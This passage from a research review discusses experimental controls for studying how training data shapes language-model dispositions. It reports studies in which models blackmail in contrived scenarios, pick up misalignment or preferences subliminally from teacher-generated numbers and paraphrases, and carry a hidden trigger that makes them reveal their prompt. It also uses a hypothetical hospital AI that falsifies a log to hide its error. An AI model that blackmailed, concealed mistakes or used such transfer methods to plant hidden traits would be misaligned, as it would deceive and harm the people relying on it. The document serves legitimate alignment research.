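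*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes another case in which targeted deletion worked, also involving refusal. Olmo 2, an earlier model, had learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests if the user attached a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire used a probe to choose 30,000 of the 378,000 training pairs, and deleting them cut the harmful responses by 63%. Goodfire included random deletions of the same sizes for comparison.

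The top-ranked pairs help explain the success. In each of the top five, the preferred answer complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected answer refused. These pairs directly taught the behaviour Goodfire wanted to remove, whereas no such obvious set of examples teaches a model to present both sides. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced the behaviour by 78%, more than deleting the pairs did.

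### Changing the answers instead of deleting them

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that Gemini models with only supervised fine-tuning scored similarly to the finished models on safety tests. Filtering the fine-tuning data often failed to make the models safer, even though this result made it seem a natural approach. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examined three unwanted traits in Gemini 3 Flash: expressing distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and blackmailing someone in a contrived scenario.

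The team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, changing only the source of the answers. When the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model expressed doubt about the date and resorted to blackmail. It mostly did neither when trained on the original Olmo answers, which came from other companies' models. Expressions of distress depended much less on the source of the answers and decreased when the prompts changed.

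The researchers then mixed the two sets of answers. In 734 of the prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date. The table shows the results of treating these prompts differently from the rest.

| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Does the model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Yes |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini | Yes, almost as much |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
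| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| Olmo | Olmo | No |

Deleting the date prompts had almost no effect on the trait, so a developer who had tried nothing else would have concluded that they were irrelevant. If the developer had only swapped the answers, Gemini's answers to those prompts would have seemed to be the cause. Google DeepMind calls the set both sufficient and necessary for the trait, but "necessary" is too strong, given the result of deletion. Like any backfill, the swap combines the effect of removing the original answers with the effect of adding their replacements. Since removing Gemini's answers did almost nothing, nearly all the swap's effect came from the Olmo answers, which taught the model to accept the date. Without any examples of how to respond to dates, the model generalised from Gemini's other answers and still responded to dates with doubt.

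As a control, the researchers replaced a growing random share of Gemini's answers. Doubt about the date fell smoothly as that share grew, so replacing a random 7% should have removed only a small part of it. None of the other sets they tried replacing, such as refusals or role-play, reduced doubt more than would be expected from a random set of the same size.

The blackmail results are less specific. Swapping the answers to 540 role-play prompts removed the blackmail, but deleting those prompts did not, and the team suggests that Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to play a role. However, almost every set they swapped affected blackmail. Using Gemini's answers for 89 prompts involving refusals, under 1% of the data, increased it. Role-play may be only one of many causes of the blackmail.

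Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found the same contrast between deleting examples and changing their answers in four open models, using random controls for both. They selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples by estimated influence and kept the training order fixed. The table gives scores for one of the models, Olmo 2 with 7 billion weights, on a set of harmful jailbreak prompts, where a higher score is safer. In the table, the selected examples are those with the highest estimated influence in favour of refusing. The unmodified model scored 0.792.

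| What they did to the examples | Selected examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted them | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Rewrote the answers to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.795 |
| Rewrote the answers to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.346 |

Deletion had little effect in either column. Rewriting towards refusal worked only on the selected examples, while rewriting against it did as much damage with random ones. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the pattern was reversed. Rewriting towards refusal barely changed the score with either set of examples, while rewriting against it lowered the score from 0.841 to 0.416 with the selected examples and to 0.631 with random ones. Rewriting towards refusal also lowered the score on a test of harmless requests that merely look dangerous, from 0.516 to 0.252, so part of the improvement in safety was a greater tendency to refuse in general.

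## Control text written by a language model

A language model is the easiest source of control text, because researchers can use it to generate thousands of documents on any topic, at any length and in any format. But a model trained on that text can pick up traits of the model that wrote it. In Google DeepMind's experiments, a model trained on Gemini's answers picked up habits that it did not get from Olmo's answers to the same prompts. Traits can transfer even when the text shows no visible sign of them.

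### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In their main experiment, a liking for an animal passes from one model (the teacher) to another (the student) through lists of numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow the same procedure:

1. Give the teacher a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, saying that it loves cats.
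2. Ask it to continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550" with more three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining replies without the system prompt. Then ask for its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the students of a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Misalignment spread in the same way from teachers fine-tuned to behave badly, even though Cloud and colleagues had also removed numbers with negative associations.

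*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes two of the original controls used by Cloud and colleagues. In one, the unmodified model wrote the numbers for the same prompts, which shows what fine-tuning on numbers does by itself. In the other, they shuffled the teacher's numbers across all its replies, which kept every number but broke up the sequences. Shuffling sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so the signal in that model was mostly in how the numbers followed the prompt and one another.

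The signal can also be sparse. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* explains that teachers with different favourite animals produce nearly identical datasets if they always pick their most probable next token. The datasets differ in about a tenth of the tokens, and excluding those tokens from training removes most of the effect.

### How closely related the models must be

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights. Their theoretical explanation is that if teacher and student start from the same weights, then under certain conditions a student that learns to imitate the teacher's outputs, on any subject, moves in the direction the teacher moved.

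*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more concrete account. The system prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, and the student learns a similar shift because it helps to predict the teacher's numbers. Another model represents cats by a different direction, so the shift that helps it predict those numbers may have nothing to do with cats. When Blank and colleagues steered an OLMo model along its own directions for various traits, it became worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with the same traits.

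Tang and colleagues found that transfer does not always require a shared starting point, so using an unrelated generator may not avoid the problem. They used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, including versions that differ in starting weights, training data or the order of that data. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal and trained students on numbers the teachers generated. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control student did, and the median gain in probability among those students.

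| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

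Every row has far more such students than chance would produce, so an unrelated generator reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long fine-tuning that also damaged their general language ability, so the figures for Pythia may not apply to ordinary training. The OLMo models had almost no such damage.

Tang and colleagues also checked whether the models differed as labeled. The released Pythia versions labeled as having different starting weights had all reverted to the original model's weights by the first saved step. Tang and colleagues had to train their own versions, because transfer between the released ones would not have shown whether transfer occurs between models with different starting weights.

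They then tested whether number frequencies alone could pass on a preference. They took the unmodified model's lists and replaced each number with a random draw, using the frequencies with which a biased teacher chose its first number. These lists retained 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so the importance of sequence varies between models. The experiment also controlled for list length. The typical biased teacher wrote about two numbers per list, while the unmodified model wrote about 13 before filtering. The random lists kept the unmodified model's lengths, so shortness can't explain the transfer they produced.

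Subliminal learning also depends on the prompt and the training method. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen students with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. One set of students named wolves 50% of the time with the system prompt used in fine-tuning, but 13% of the time without a system prompt, close to the original model's 9%. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, although Tang and colleagues produced it that way with a simpler optimizer. Developers normally train all the weights in pretraining, so the risk may be smaller there than in LoRA experiments. But a researcher who tests for the effect with a different prompt from the one used in training could easily miss it.

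### Two authors in one comparison

Suppose the slice consists of stories by people about machines that deceive, and the control consists of stories by a language model about honest machines. The arms then differ in authorship as well as message. Let *H* be the human stories, *C* the control stories and *G* the human stories as rewritten by the model that wrote the control. The measured effect is

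*B*(*R* + *H*) − *B*(*R* + *C*) = [*B*(*R* + *G*) − *B*(*R* + *C*)] + [*B*(*R* + *H*) − *B*(*R* + *G*)].

The first bracket is the effect of the message when one model has written everything. The second is the effect of changing the author while keeping the message. If models trained on *H*, *G* and *C* gave deceptive answers 12%, 10% and 9% of the time, the stories would appear to raise deception by three percentage points, but two of those points would come from authorship.

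The same split applies when a different language model writes the text for each arm. The writing model's influence need not be subliminal, since models also tend to reuse certain phrases and plots. This influence could contribute to the effect shared by Tice and colleagues' aligned and misaligned documents.

### One generator, one set of prompts

When both arms can be synthetic, the obvious remedy is to have one model write both. But in the experiment by Cloud and colleagues, the same model wrote the cat-lover's numbers and the control numbers, and only the system prompt differed. An instruction such as "you are an AI that enjoys deceiving people" might turn the generator into a teacher with that trait. The prompts therefore have to match too:

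1. Write a list of situations without deciding how the AI behaves in them.
2. Put each situation into the same template twice, changing only the sentence that specifies what the AI does. Ask for a document about that behaviour rather than telling the generator to adopt it.
3. Use the same model version and sampling settings for both documents.
4. Apply the same filters to both, and if one document fails, discard its partner as well.
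5. Match the token counts and the amount of repetition.

Tang and colleagues did most of this in a second experiment. They had Qwen3-32B write documents that mention in passing how much people love bears, and control documents that mention some neutral detail, such as a lighthouse. For example, an imitation encyclopaedia article about an autumn festival mentions bears on the festival's posters, and a control article about an ice hockey team mentions a lighthouse on the team's uniforms. They paired each control document with a bear document, matching the two on the kind of source imitated, voice and length.

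In 26 of 30 pairings of different models, teachers trained on the bear documents passed on the preference more than teachers trained on the control documents did. Here the student wrote its own text and learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which provide more information than finished text.

The filtering differed more between the bear and control documents than the writing did. About 8,000 of 10,000 bear documents remained, but only about 8,000 of 60,000 control documents, because Tang and colleagues removed any control document that mentioned an animal. Such selection can matter even when the text is random. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained a small Llama model on uniformly random numbers. They estimated how training on each number would affect the model's favourite animal,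 then excluded the 27% that they estimated would most reduce its preference for elephants. The model chose elephants 80% of the time, up from 17% before training. Excluding numbers chosen at random made almost no difference.

Long and Paulo chose the numbers to have this effect, so an ordinary quality filter should have a much smaller one. But a filter that rejects one document in five from one arm and seven in eight from the other may still leave two quite different samples of the generator's writing. Discarding documents in pairs avoids most of this difference.

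### Paraphrasing both arms

If the slice is natural text, researchers can instead pass both arms through the same paraphraser. Paraphrasing only one would add the paraphraser's traits to that arm alone, as Gisler and colleagues demonstrated. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. They dropped any paraphrase that another model scored at 0.95 or less out of 1 for faithfulness, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases.

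The control was a model fine-tuned on paraphrases that GPT-4.1 nano wrote without the system prompt. Compared with this control, the preference for dolphins was 19 points higher and the preference for eagles 11 points higher. Elephants and wolves gained two or three points, and the gain for owls was not significant. The effect was about as strong when the sentences insulted the animal. When a model prompted to love dolphins paraphrased claims that dolphins are vicious bullies, its student's preference for dolphins was still 18 points above the control's. Fine-tuning on control paraphrases of the same insults barely changed the preference, so frequent mention of dolphins was not the cause.

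In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, Xin (2026) audited GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice questions made by cutting a passage out of a real document and having a model invent wrong replacements. The right answer is always the original text and the wrong ones are always synthetic, so a model could learn to choose whatever looks authentic instead of reasoning. Xin applied the same paraphrasing to both the original and the synthetic text.

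For the control data, Xin paraphrased every answer option in mathematics and science, right or wrong. In code, Xin changed only variable names, formatting and comments, because a paraphraser might repair the error in a wrong answer and leave the question with two right answers. In all ten code questions that Xin inspected, the wrong answer differed from the right one by a single change, such as < turned into >. Xin also capped the amount of data from each subject equally in both arms, so that neither arm had more to train on.

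Xin then used reinforcement learning to train one model on the original questions and another on the control questions. In the key test, every option was a paraphrase except one authentic-looking wrong answer. If training on the original data had taught a model to rely on authenticity, that answer should have lowered its accuracy more than the control's. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points for the model trained on original data and 2.7 points for the control. Xin concludes that the model did not use the difference between real and synthetic text within this training budget.

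The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Each model was trained once, for 60 steps, and the test had 900 questions. On fully paraphrased questions the two models scored 21% and 23%, while guessing among four options would give 25%. Models that can barely do the task may not have learned any strategy. Both also scored about seven points lower on the paraphrased questions than on the originals, so the paraphrasing may have damaged some questions or removed a cue that both models used.

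### Permuting the answers

When the training data consists of short answers to prompts, researchers can build a control by rearranging the existing answers instead of writing new text. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) did this in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, which studied whether coding skill can pass through text unrelated to code.

The researchers trained a copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small public model, to write better code, and used this copy as the teacher. They then collected prompts that offer two ordinary words, choosing those for which the original model gave both words almost equal probability. In one prompt, the options for the next word in a list are "jacket" and "tie". The original model gave "tie" a probability of 50.44%, and the teacher chose "jacket". The researchers trained a student, which started from the original model, on 5,664 such choices.

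In the control, each prompt still gets one of its own two words, and three conditions hold. Each word appears as often as in the teacher's answers. Among prompts of similar difficulty, measured by how close the original model was to a tie, the control's answers differ from the original model's choices as often as the teacher's do. The control's answers match the teacher's on half the prompts, as expected by chance. This invented example with four equally difficult prompts meets all three conditions.

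| Options | Original model | Teacher | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| jacket, tie | tie | jacket | tie |
| jacket, tie | tie | tie | jacket |
| apple, skirt | apple | apple | apple |
| liver, eye | liver | eye | eye |

The teacher and control columns contain the same four words and agree on two prompts. Each column differs from the original model on two prompts. With thousands of prompts, finding such an arrangement requires integer programming, a standard method for solving problems with yes-or-no choices, and sometimes no such arrangement exists.

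On HumanEval+, a test of 164 programming problems, the original model scored 43.3%, the student 51.2% and the control 45.9%. About a third of the student's 7.9-point gain also appeared when the teacher's choices were scrambled, so without the control, Zhang and colleagues might have credited those choices with the whole gain. The remaining 5.3 points can't come from word frequencies or difficulty. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five new teachers and sets of prompts, the student outscored the control in all 15 comparisons, by an average of 4.8 points.

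Teachers from incompatible original models passed nothing on to the student, but they also differed from it in size or tokenization. Zhang and colleagues measured abilities, but the same control would suit a study of dispositions based on ratings or multiple-choice answers. The control doesn't work for long documents, because an ending moved from one story to another would no longer make sense.

### Checking a matched pair

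Suppose researchers want to know whether stories about AIs that hide their mistakes make a model deceptive. In one pair, both documents are news features of about 600 tokens in which a hospital's scheduling AI books two operations into one theatre at the same time. In the slice document, the AI alters the log to hide the mistake, and a nurse finds out. In the control document, the AI reports the clash, and the nurse moves an operation. The same generator wrote both documents from the same template. The researchers have 5,000 such pairs and measure the following.

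| | Slice | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 600 | 600 |
| Documents under 400 tokens | 5% | 30% |
| Documents over 800 tokens | 5% | 30% |
| Mean loss per token, in nats | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Perplexity | 10.0 | 12.2 |

The mean lengths match, but the control has many more short and long documents. Perhaps some stories about an honest AI end early, while others continue into a long discussion of hospital policy. The researchers could keep only the pairs whose lengths differ by less than 10%. Shortening the longer document would be worse, because it could remove the ending, where the AI's behaviour becomes clear.

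Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss, and measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Researchers should calculate it before training, using the model they are about to train. Here the control text has higher perplexity, which could be a confound, as with the crude jokes. A gap can also be a sign of different authors, since a model tends to predict text from a closely related model more easily. The experiments by Blank and colleagues suggest a more specific test, in which researchers shift the model's internal activity towards deception and check whether this improves its predictions for one arm more than the other. A difference is informative only if the researchers have first hidden the passages about deception.

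The third check is whether a classifier can tell the arms apart. Given the whole text, it would succeed by detecting whether the AI lied, so it should use only features unrelated to the message. Xin used five, including the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. The usual score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random document from one arm above a random document from the other, so 0.5 is chance. Xin's better classifier scored 0.562 overall at telling real answers from synthetic ones, so the two differed only slightly on these features.

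On code, the same classifier scored 0.416. Xin attributes this to right and wrong answers being nearly identical, but identical groups should give about 0.5, which is close to the 0.503 that a simpler classifier scored. With more than 100,000 options, chance can't explain the difference. One possible cause is that near-identical answers fell on both sides of the split between training and test data. A classifier that memorised a right answer in training would then label the nearly identical wrong answer in the test data as right. For the hospital stories, the researchers should keep both documents of a pair on the same side of the split.

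Passing all three checks would not rule out a subliminal difference. The paraphrases by Gisler and colleagues passed a check for faithfulness and a search for telltale words, but still transmitted a love of dolphins. A stronger test is to repeat the experiment with an unrelated model writing the text for both arms. If the stories about hidden mistakes still make the trained model more deceptive, the effect is unlikely to come from the traits of one generator.

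## Keeping each document's place in the training run

Two arms can differ in when the model trains on each document, even if researchers have matched the documents. Deleting text moves everything after it earlier in training, when the learning rate may be higher.

Adding text usually means reshuffling the whole mixture. Tice and colleagues reshuffled theirs when they spread synthetic documents through pretraining, and they suggest that this may have made the models' abilities fluctuate. Reshuffling can't be the only reason, because a model that got aligned documents only in midtraining scored eight percentage points lower on PIQA than the baseline, even though the two shared a pretraining run.

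How much a document's position matters depends on the outcome being measured. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) found that the training passages a model with 12 billion weights could continue word for word came about equally from all parts of the run, so order had little effect on memorisation. But in *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) added a faint watermark of random noise to some training text and could detect recent watermarks in the model more reliably than old ones. They also found that much of what a model gains from a batch fades as training continues. A researcher can't know in advance whether position will matter for a given disposition.

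### Early, late or throughout

Tice and colleagues added their documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs at different stages of training. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the article questions, before and after post-training. The prompt for the post-trained models contained only answering instructions.

| Stages with synthetic documents | Synthetic tokens | Misaligned documents, before / after | Aligned documents, before / after |
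|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7 / 34.9 | 44.7 / 34.9 |
| Pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | 50.8 / 26.9 | 9.2 / 13.2 |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2 / 44.6 | 6.0 / 24.2 |
| A short stage after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 73.5 / 45.7 | 0.9 / 15.2 |

Before post-training, the documents had the largest effect when they came last. After post-training, the model behaved better than the baseline when misaligned documents were spread through the whole run (26.9% against 34.9%), and worse when the same kind of documents were inserted late (44.6% and 45.7%). These results alone do not establish that early exposure to stories about bad AIs protects a model or that late exposure makes it behave worse.

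However, the amount of text changed along with its position. The model with documents throughout got eleven times as many synthetic tokens as either of the late models. It got the same half a billion tokens in midtraining as the midtraining-only model, plus another 5 billion in pretraining. The protection could come from seeing those tokens early or from seeing so many of them. With one run per arm, some of the gap could also be chance.

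The short final stage differed in other ways. Half of its text was synthetic, compared with about 1% in the other arms. Midtraining had ended with a learning rate of zero, and Tice and colleagues raised the rate back to its midtraining peak for about 240 more steps. They don't report a model given this stage without synthetic documents, so we don't know what the restart did by itself.

Two more arms would help to separate amount from position. One would get all 5.5 billion misaligned tokens in midtraining. If the amount caused the protection, this model should also finish below the baseline. The other would get half a billion tokens spread over the whole run. If early placement is enough, it should finish below the baseline too. Neither arm is a perfect control, because changing the number of synthetic tokens in a stage without changing its length also changes their share of that stage. Putting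 5.5 billion tokens into midtraining would raise their share there from 1% to about 10%.

### Changing the pronouns and nothing else

Researchers who aren't studying the effect of a document's position can hold it fixed by editing the document in place. Biderman and colleagues built the Pythia models for experiments of this kind. They released 16 models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion weights, with 154 checkpoints of each and the exact order of the training data.

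One study of gender bias took four of its models back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens (7% of the run) before the end of training. It then repeated the rest of the run with the same data in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the model with 1.4 billion weights, it also repeated the last 63 billion tokens (21%) in the same way. The order was kept fixed because the order itself may affect bias.

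The first bias test was a modified version of WinoBias, in which the model reads a sentence about two people with different occupations and chooses "him" or "her" for one of them. The share of stereotyped answers fell in every retrained model, and the 6.9-billion-weight model went from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the other. In the second test, CrowS-Pairs, the model compares a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped version. Its preference for the stereotyped version fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started with more bias. Scores on LAMBADA, a general test of predicting a passage's last word, barely changed.

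Order and subject matter can't explain these results, but the edit both made "she" more common overall and changed which occupations "she" appears with. A model that answered "her" every time would give the stereotyped answer to half the questions on a balanced test, so it would look unbiased.

Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the experiment on two OLMo 2 models with a better test, in which the model chooses which of two professions a pronoun refers to. Always preferring "her" doesn't help the model, because the pronoun is already in the question. They edited only documents that mention professions for which the model showed bias and, in separate experiments, changed the pronouns to feminine or to masculine. Both edits reduced the bias in both models.

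The researchers trained each version three times because even identical reruns gave different results. They attribute this to unavoidable noise from splitting the work across many processors. In a related experiment on factual questions, results from three runs on the same unedited batches had standard deviations of 0.8 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on the model and test. Repeated runs are therefore still needed when the order is fixed.

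### Comments inside the documents

Researchers can also add text without moving anything else. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model write comments on about 51 million documents, a tenth of a corpus of 500 billion tokens. The first-person comments average 53 tokens and assess the preceding text against a written constitution. Half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful, and half from a random sample of the rest.

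Each annotated document gets its own training sequence, with space reserved for the comment, so adding the comment doesn't displace other text. The software also prevents the model from using the comment to predict the words after it, and numbers those words' positions as if the comment weren't there. The model therefore learns to predict the rest of the document as it would have without the comment. Minder and colleagues trained five versions of a model with 3 billion weights.

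| Arm | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Vanilla | No comments |
| Filtered | No comments, and no learning from harmful documents, which stay in place |
| Early | Comments throughout training |
| Late | Comments only in midtraining |
| Both | Comments throughout training and again in midtraining |

The early and late arms learn from exactly the same tokens. In the late arm's midtraining, the annotated documents appear a second time, but only as context for predicting the comments. The arms therefore don't differ in how much data they learn from, a difference that complicates the results from Tice and colleagues. They still aren't matched in every respect. The repeated documents don't fill their sequences, so the late arm's final stage took about 73,000 steps, compared with 25,000 for the stage it replaced.

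All five models then got the same fine-tuning on answers written in the same persona as the comments. One test used moral dilemmas in which an AI can take a risky, misaligned action, such as hiding fabricated results in a drug trial. The early model did 19 percentage points better than the late one and 18 points better than the vanilla one, so late comments didn't help on this test. The early model also beat the late one by 14 points on difficult questions about following the constitution. The late model resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) at least as well as the early one.

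So the best time to add the comments depends on the disposition. It may also depend on scale. With 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, the early model beat the late one by only about 4 points on the dilemmas. A researcher who tested only at that scale might have concluded that timing hardly mattered.

The content of the comments matters too. In the smaller model, replacing them with summaries of the document, or writing them in the third person, left scores on the constitution test close to the vanilla model's. Extra synthetic text therefore can't explain the improvement on that test. But the early model's advantage on the dilemmas depended on fine-tuning that matched the comments, and mostly disappeared when Minder and colleagues fine-tuned on the original answers to the same prompts. They trained with a single seed, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

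### Switching off learning on part of a document

The filtered arm in that study uses loss masking, which keeps the documents in the run but excludes the model's errors on them from the weight updates. This preserves the document order and the number of training steps, though the model learns from fewer tokens.

Masking can also change how much the other tokens count. Suppose a batch has *N* tokens and the software masks *k* of them. If it averages the loss over the tokens that remain, each one counts

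*N*/(*N* − *k*)

times as much as before. With 30% of a batch masked, that is 1.43 times. If the software divides by *N* instead, each token keeps its old weight, but the batch as a whole has a smaller total loss. Researchers should report which they used, especially if masked documents cluster in certain batches.

The same method works on single words. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compares two kinds of token filter with dropping whole documents as ways to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. If an article about growing vegetables mentioned salmonella once, dropping the document would also remove the gardening content, whereas a token filter would affect only the medical phrase.

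| | Documents dropped | Loss masking | Token removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to medical tokens | Deleted with their documents | Stay visible, but the model isn't trained to predict them | A placeholder takes their place, with no training on it |
| Harmless text in the same document | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Fine-tuning needed to restore medical performance (documents dropped = 1) | 1 | 2 | About 9 |
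| Refusal of health questions after refusal training | Hard to confine to health | Slightly less than unfiltered model | Twice as much as unfiltered model |

The fine-tuning figures are for the largest models. At that size, an unfiltered model could match the token-removal model's loss on medical text with 1/7,000 of the computing power, and the document-removal model's loss with about 1/30. In models with 521 million parameters, removing tokens also hurt performance on biology less than removing documents did, for the same drop in performance on medicine.

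These experiments measured knowledge and how well refusal training worked afterwards, not deception or flattery. The paper suggests that its results probably extend to filtering for misalignment, but doesn't test this.

### What the surrounding text still teaches

Restoring medical performance took more than four times as much fine-tuning after token removal as after loss masking. This suggests that a model learns something about medicine just by using medical words as context. For example, having some idea of what surgeons do helps a model predict the harmless words that follow "the surgeon opened the".

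Removal blocks that route but leaves a gap in the text, and the model may be able to guess what is missing from the surrounding words. If researchers hide the sentence in which a hospital's AI falsifies a log, the model still trains on the nurse's discovery of the lie and the inquiry that follows. Hiding those passages too would leave little of the story, and the experiment would begin to resemble deleting the whole document. Classifiers can also miss relevant passages, because they look for words related to a topic, and a passage can teach a behaviour without using any of them.

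An experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues shows how much a narrow edit can miss. They looked for facts that a model had just learned, such as the capital of France, and went back to the stretch of training before it learned them. In that stretch, they replaced every document that mentioned both terms of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". This changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents, depending on the model and the stretch. Accuracy on these facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

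Learning stopped completely only when Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that mentioned either name, which was 17% to 44% of the documents. Replacing that many documents keeps the rest in order but changes the mix of topics, so it brings back the confound that in-place editing was meant to avoid. They describe this as a trade-off, since small edits allow precise conclusions but may have no effect.

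### Ten experiments in one run

Small edits also allow several experiments to share one expensive training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments while training a single model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens. The inserted material included facts about invented people and places, school mathematics problems, answers to test questions, and a hidden trigger that makes the model reveal its prompt. Most of this material replaced original text, and the experiments together altered 1.8% of the tokens. The rest of the data kept its order, so the original OLMo 2 model could serve as the baseline.

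The two models' training losses rose and fell together as they went through the data. On 10,000 questions not used in the experiments, the original model scored 55.5% and the altered one 55.2%. Bordt and Pawelczyk also reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies that had each used separate training runs.

Sharing a run creates a new possible confound, because one experiment's text might affect another's outcome. Let *Y*ᵢ(*E*) be the outcome of experiment *i* in a run that contains the set of experiments *E*. The experiments are independent if, for every set *T* of the others,

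*Y*ᵢ({*i*}) = *Y*ᵢ({*i*} ∪ *T*),

where the equals sign means that the two outcomes have the same probability distribution. Checking every possible set would take far more training than running the experiments separately. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead took a partly trained model and continued its training for a short time with the text of one experiment, which made up about 1% of the data. They then measured the outcomes of all the experiments, and repeated this for each one and for all of them together.

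The researchers checked whether this test could detect interference by trying it on standard benchmarks, where they expected some. Training on the answers to an easy set of science questions raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 points. They found no significant interference among their own ten experiments, although the test didn't suit the one on verbatim memorisation. A short test could also miss effects that build up slowly.

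They warn that the method may fail when an experiment changes a large part of the data, or when two experiments target similar behaviours. Studies of dispositions are especially prone to the second problem. Misbehaviour can spread, as in emergent misalignment, so documents meant to teach flattery might also affect a test of deception in the same run. Researchers could first try each set of documents on a partly trained model, and give separate runs to any that interfere. The partly trained model would also need post-training before the test, since post-training reversed the effect of misaligned documents in one of the arms that Tice and colleagues trained.

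## Which control removes which confound

An in-place edit keeps every document where it was but, like every other control, can still leave the arms different in other ways. In the table below, "matched" means that the control makes the two arms alike on that feature, "open" means that it lets them differ, and "optional" means that researchers can match the feature within the same design but must take steps to do so. Each row compares an arm trained with the slice to its control, except for random removal, where both arms have lost the same number of examples.

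| Control | Quantity | Repetition | Topic | Style | Length | Position | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | Open | Matched | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Backfill by repetition | Matched | Open | Open | Open | Open | Optional | Open |
| Token-matched unrelated text | Matched | Optional | Open | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Random removal | Partly | Matched | Open | Open | Open | Partly | Open |
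| Opposite content | Optional | Optional | Matched | Partly | Optional | Optional | Partly |
| Reweighting | Open | Open | Partly | Partly | Open | Open | Open |
| Paraphrase matching | Open | Open | Open | Partly | Open | Open | Partly |
| In-place edit | Matched | Matched | Partly | Partly | Partly | Matched | Optional |

Reweighting and paraphrasing work best as additions to another control. Reweighting restores broad topics that a filter has reduced, but, like repetition, it makes some documents count several times. Paraphrasing both arms with one model makes their style and authorship more alike but changes little else.

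The optional cells are easy to overlook because a study can truthfully describe its arms as token-matched and still leave these features unmatched. In the quarantine-mode experiments, for example, the arms had equal token totals but different amounts of repetition. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) gives this kind of difference as the reason small data-mixture experiments fail to predict larger runs.

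Several of the experiments show that a comparison without controls overstates the effect of the subset. Extra web text produced nearly all of one gain that would have looked like an effect of code, and deleting random examples reduced the tendency to present both sides as much as deleting the suspect ones did.

In the post-trained models from Tice and colleagues, filtering out text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices, but so did adding documents about misaligned AIs throughout training. If text about misaligned AIs had a single effect, removing it and adding more of it should have moved the rate in opposite directions. But the filter also removed a lot of neutral writing, and the added documents were synthetic, so the two experiments did not vary the same thing.

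The cases also differ in whether the message matters more than the topic. In OpenAI's chat tests, documents about good and bad AIs had similar effects. But *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared GPT-4o models fine-tuned on correct and incorrect advice, with three seeds per dataset, and found misalignment only after the incorrect advice. One possible reason is that the fine-tuning examples show the assistant itself behaving badly, while the documents describe other AIs and often treat their misconduct as a problem to fix.

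### How much identical recipes differ

Even perfectly matched arms can differ by chance. A number called the seed determines a training run's initial weights and the order of its data, both of which are usually random, so a different seed produces a different model. Most pretraining comparisons use one run per arm, so they can't measure this variation. Tice and colleagues' error bars don't include it either, since they cover only differences between prompts.

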